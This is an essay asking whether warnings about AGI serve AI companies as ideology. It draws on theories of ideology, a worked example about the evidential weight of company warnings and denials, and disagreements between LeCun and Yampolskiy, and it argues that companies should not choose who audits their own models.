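In wartime, a general might use the threat of an enemy attack to postpone an election, and the threat could still be real. Citizens who object to the general's power should then argue about the election instead of denying that there is an enemy.

The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways to criticise an ideology, which help to separate these objections (discussed in Buchanan and Levinson, *Theories of Ideology*, 2025). An epistemic criticism is that people have formed or accepted the ideology's beliefs in a faulty way, which usually leaves them with false or badly supported ones. A functional criticism is that the beliefs do harm, typically by supporting an unjust social order. A genetic criticism is that the beliefs have a discreditable origin. In the general's case, the functional criticism could be right even if the epistemic one is wrong.

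If an ideology is any set of beliefs that helps sustain a group's power, it can consist entirely of true beliefs. The philosopher Tommie Shelby uses a stricter definition, under which an ideology misrepresents social reality and supports injustice through that misrepresentation. A critic who uses Shelby's definition has to show that warnings about AGI help the companies, and also that the broader view those warnings belong to is distorted in some way.

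The idea that AGI is inevitable, which critics such as Evgeny Morozov have attacked, is the best candidate for a distortion that serves AI companies. Buchanan and Levinson note that in Marxist accounts, ideology makes a society divided by class look natural or unavoidable. Talk of inevitability could likewise make AI companies' decisions look unavoidable. That would be a distortion even if every warning about AGI's dangers were accurate.

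Theorists mostly use the concept of ideology to explain why people put up with injustice. Most Americans polled in 2026 thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so fear of AI doesn't seem to have made Americans accept what the companies are doing. A feeling that nobody can stop AI would explain acceptance better than fear does.

Buchanan and Levinson also argue that if ideology distorts the thinking of a whole society, critics who live in that society need some reason to believe that they have escaped it. Critics of AGI have interests of their own. For example, a writer or professor whose skills AGI would make less valuable has a reason to hope that AGI is a myth.

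Buchanan argues that people who see past the beliefs of their time, such as the first British campaigners against slavery, tend to be privileged enough to dissent without ruining themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75 and famous when he left Google, was in that position, and so is a tenured professor who thinks Hinton is wrong. Such privilege may help explain who speaks up, but we can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

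### Who gains from denying the danger?

Companies and investors can also profit if people think AI is safe, because they face fewer rules and shorter delays and can sell more chips. If Amodei's financial interest is a reason to doubt his warnings, then Marc Andreessen's and Jensen Huang's financial interests are a reason to doubt their reassurance.

Some executives have used the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention to existential threats at the UK's 2023 summit and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Timnit Gebru, one of the industry's fiercest critics, makes much the same argument, and she would hardly accept that it is wrong because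 it also suits Meta.

The calculation for warnings works for denials too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company profits when people feel safe, and that it would deny the danger with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.95 if it were not. Its denial is weak evidence, lowering the probability that the danger is real from 30% to 24%. Suppose the same company would issue a warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. Its warning would raise the probability from 30% to 72%. Courts use similar reasoning when they give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it.

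Anyone can examine the reasons Yann LeCun gives for not being worried. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including LeCun. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. He compared this to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

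LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Across all the podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They made no claims about anyone's motives, and what people say on a podcast may not be what convinced them in private. But engineers can test whether an AI assistant blocks manipulation without knowing who owns shares in which companies.

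### What the interest claim can establish

A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it. The rule applies even if the judge is honest and would have reached the right verdict, and applying it doesn't suggest that the company is guilty. The interest claim supports a similar rule for AI companies. Whether or not AGI is coming, a company shouldn't have the final say on whether its own model is safe, or choose who checks it.

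A company can still give evidence under this rule. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about their newest models, and a government that refused to listen to them would make worse decisions. Governments should ask for the developers' test results, let outsiders repeat the tests, and leave the decision to someone who doesn't gain from it. The same applies to a company that insists there is no danger.

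A government can't work out how much to prepare for AGI from the claim that AGI warnings serve AI companies. The forum post *AGI Hype* makes that claim but leaves open whether AGI is coming. It goes too far in saying that it is "impossible to present evidence" on companies' intentions, because Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's private emails public. But it sensibly advises basing policy on arguments and research from across the field instead of on what Sam Altman says. In the comments, its author accepts that such a review might find AGI extremely likely.

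Another commenter objects that people make a serious mistake if they treat AGI as very unlikely merely because hype about it helps Altman, and then choose policies on that basis. The objection is right about policies such as a limit on how fast AI may improve, which are hard to justify without some estimate of the danger, but rules about who checks the companies don't require one. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and someone who thinks AGI is a myth has as much reason to object to that as someone who expects it next year.
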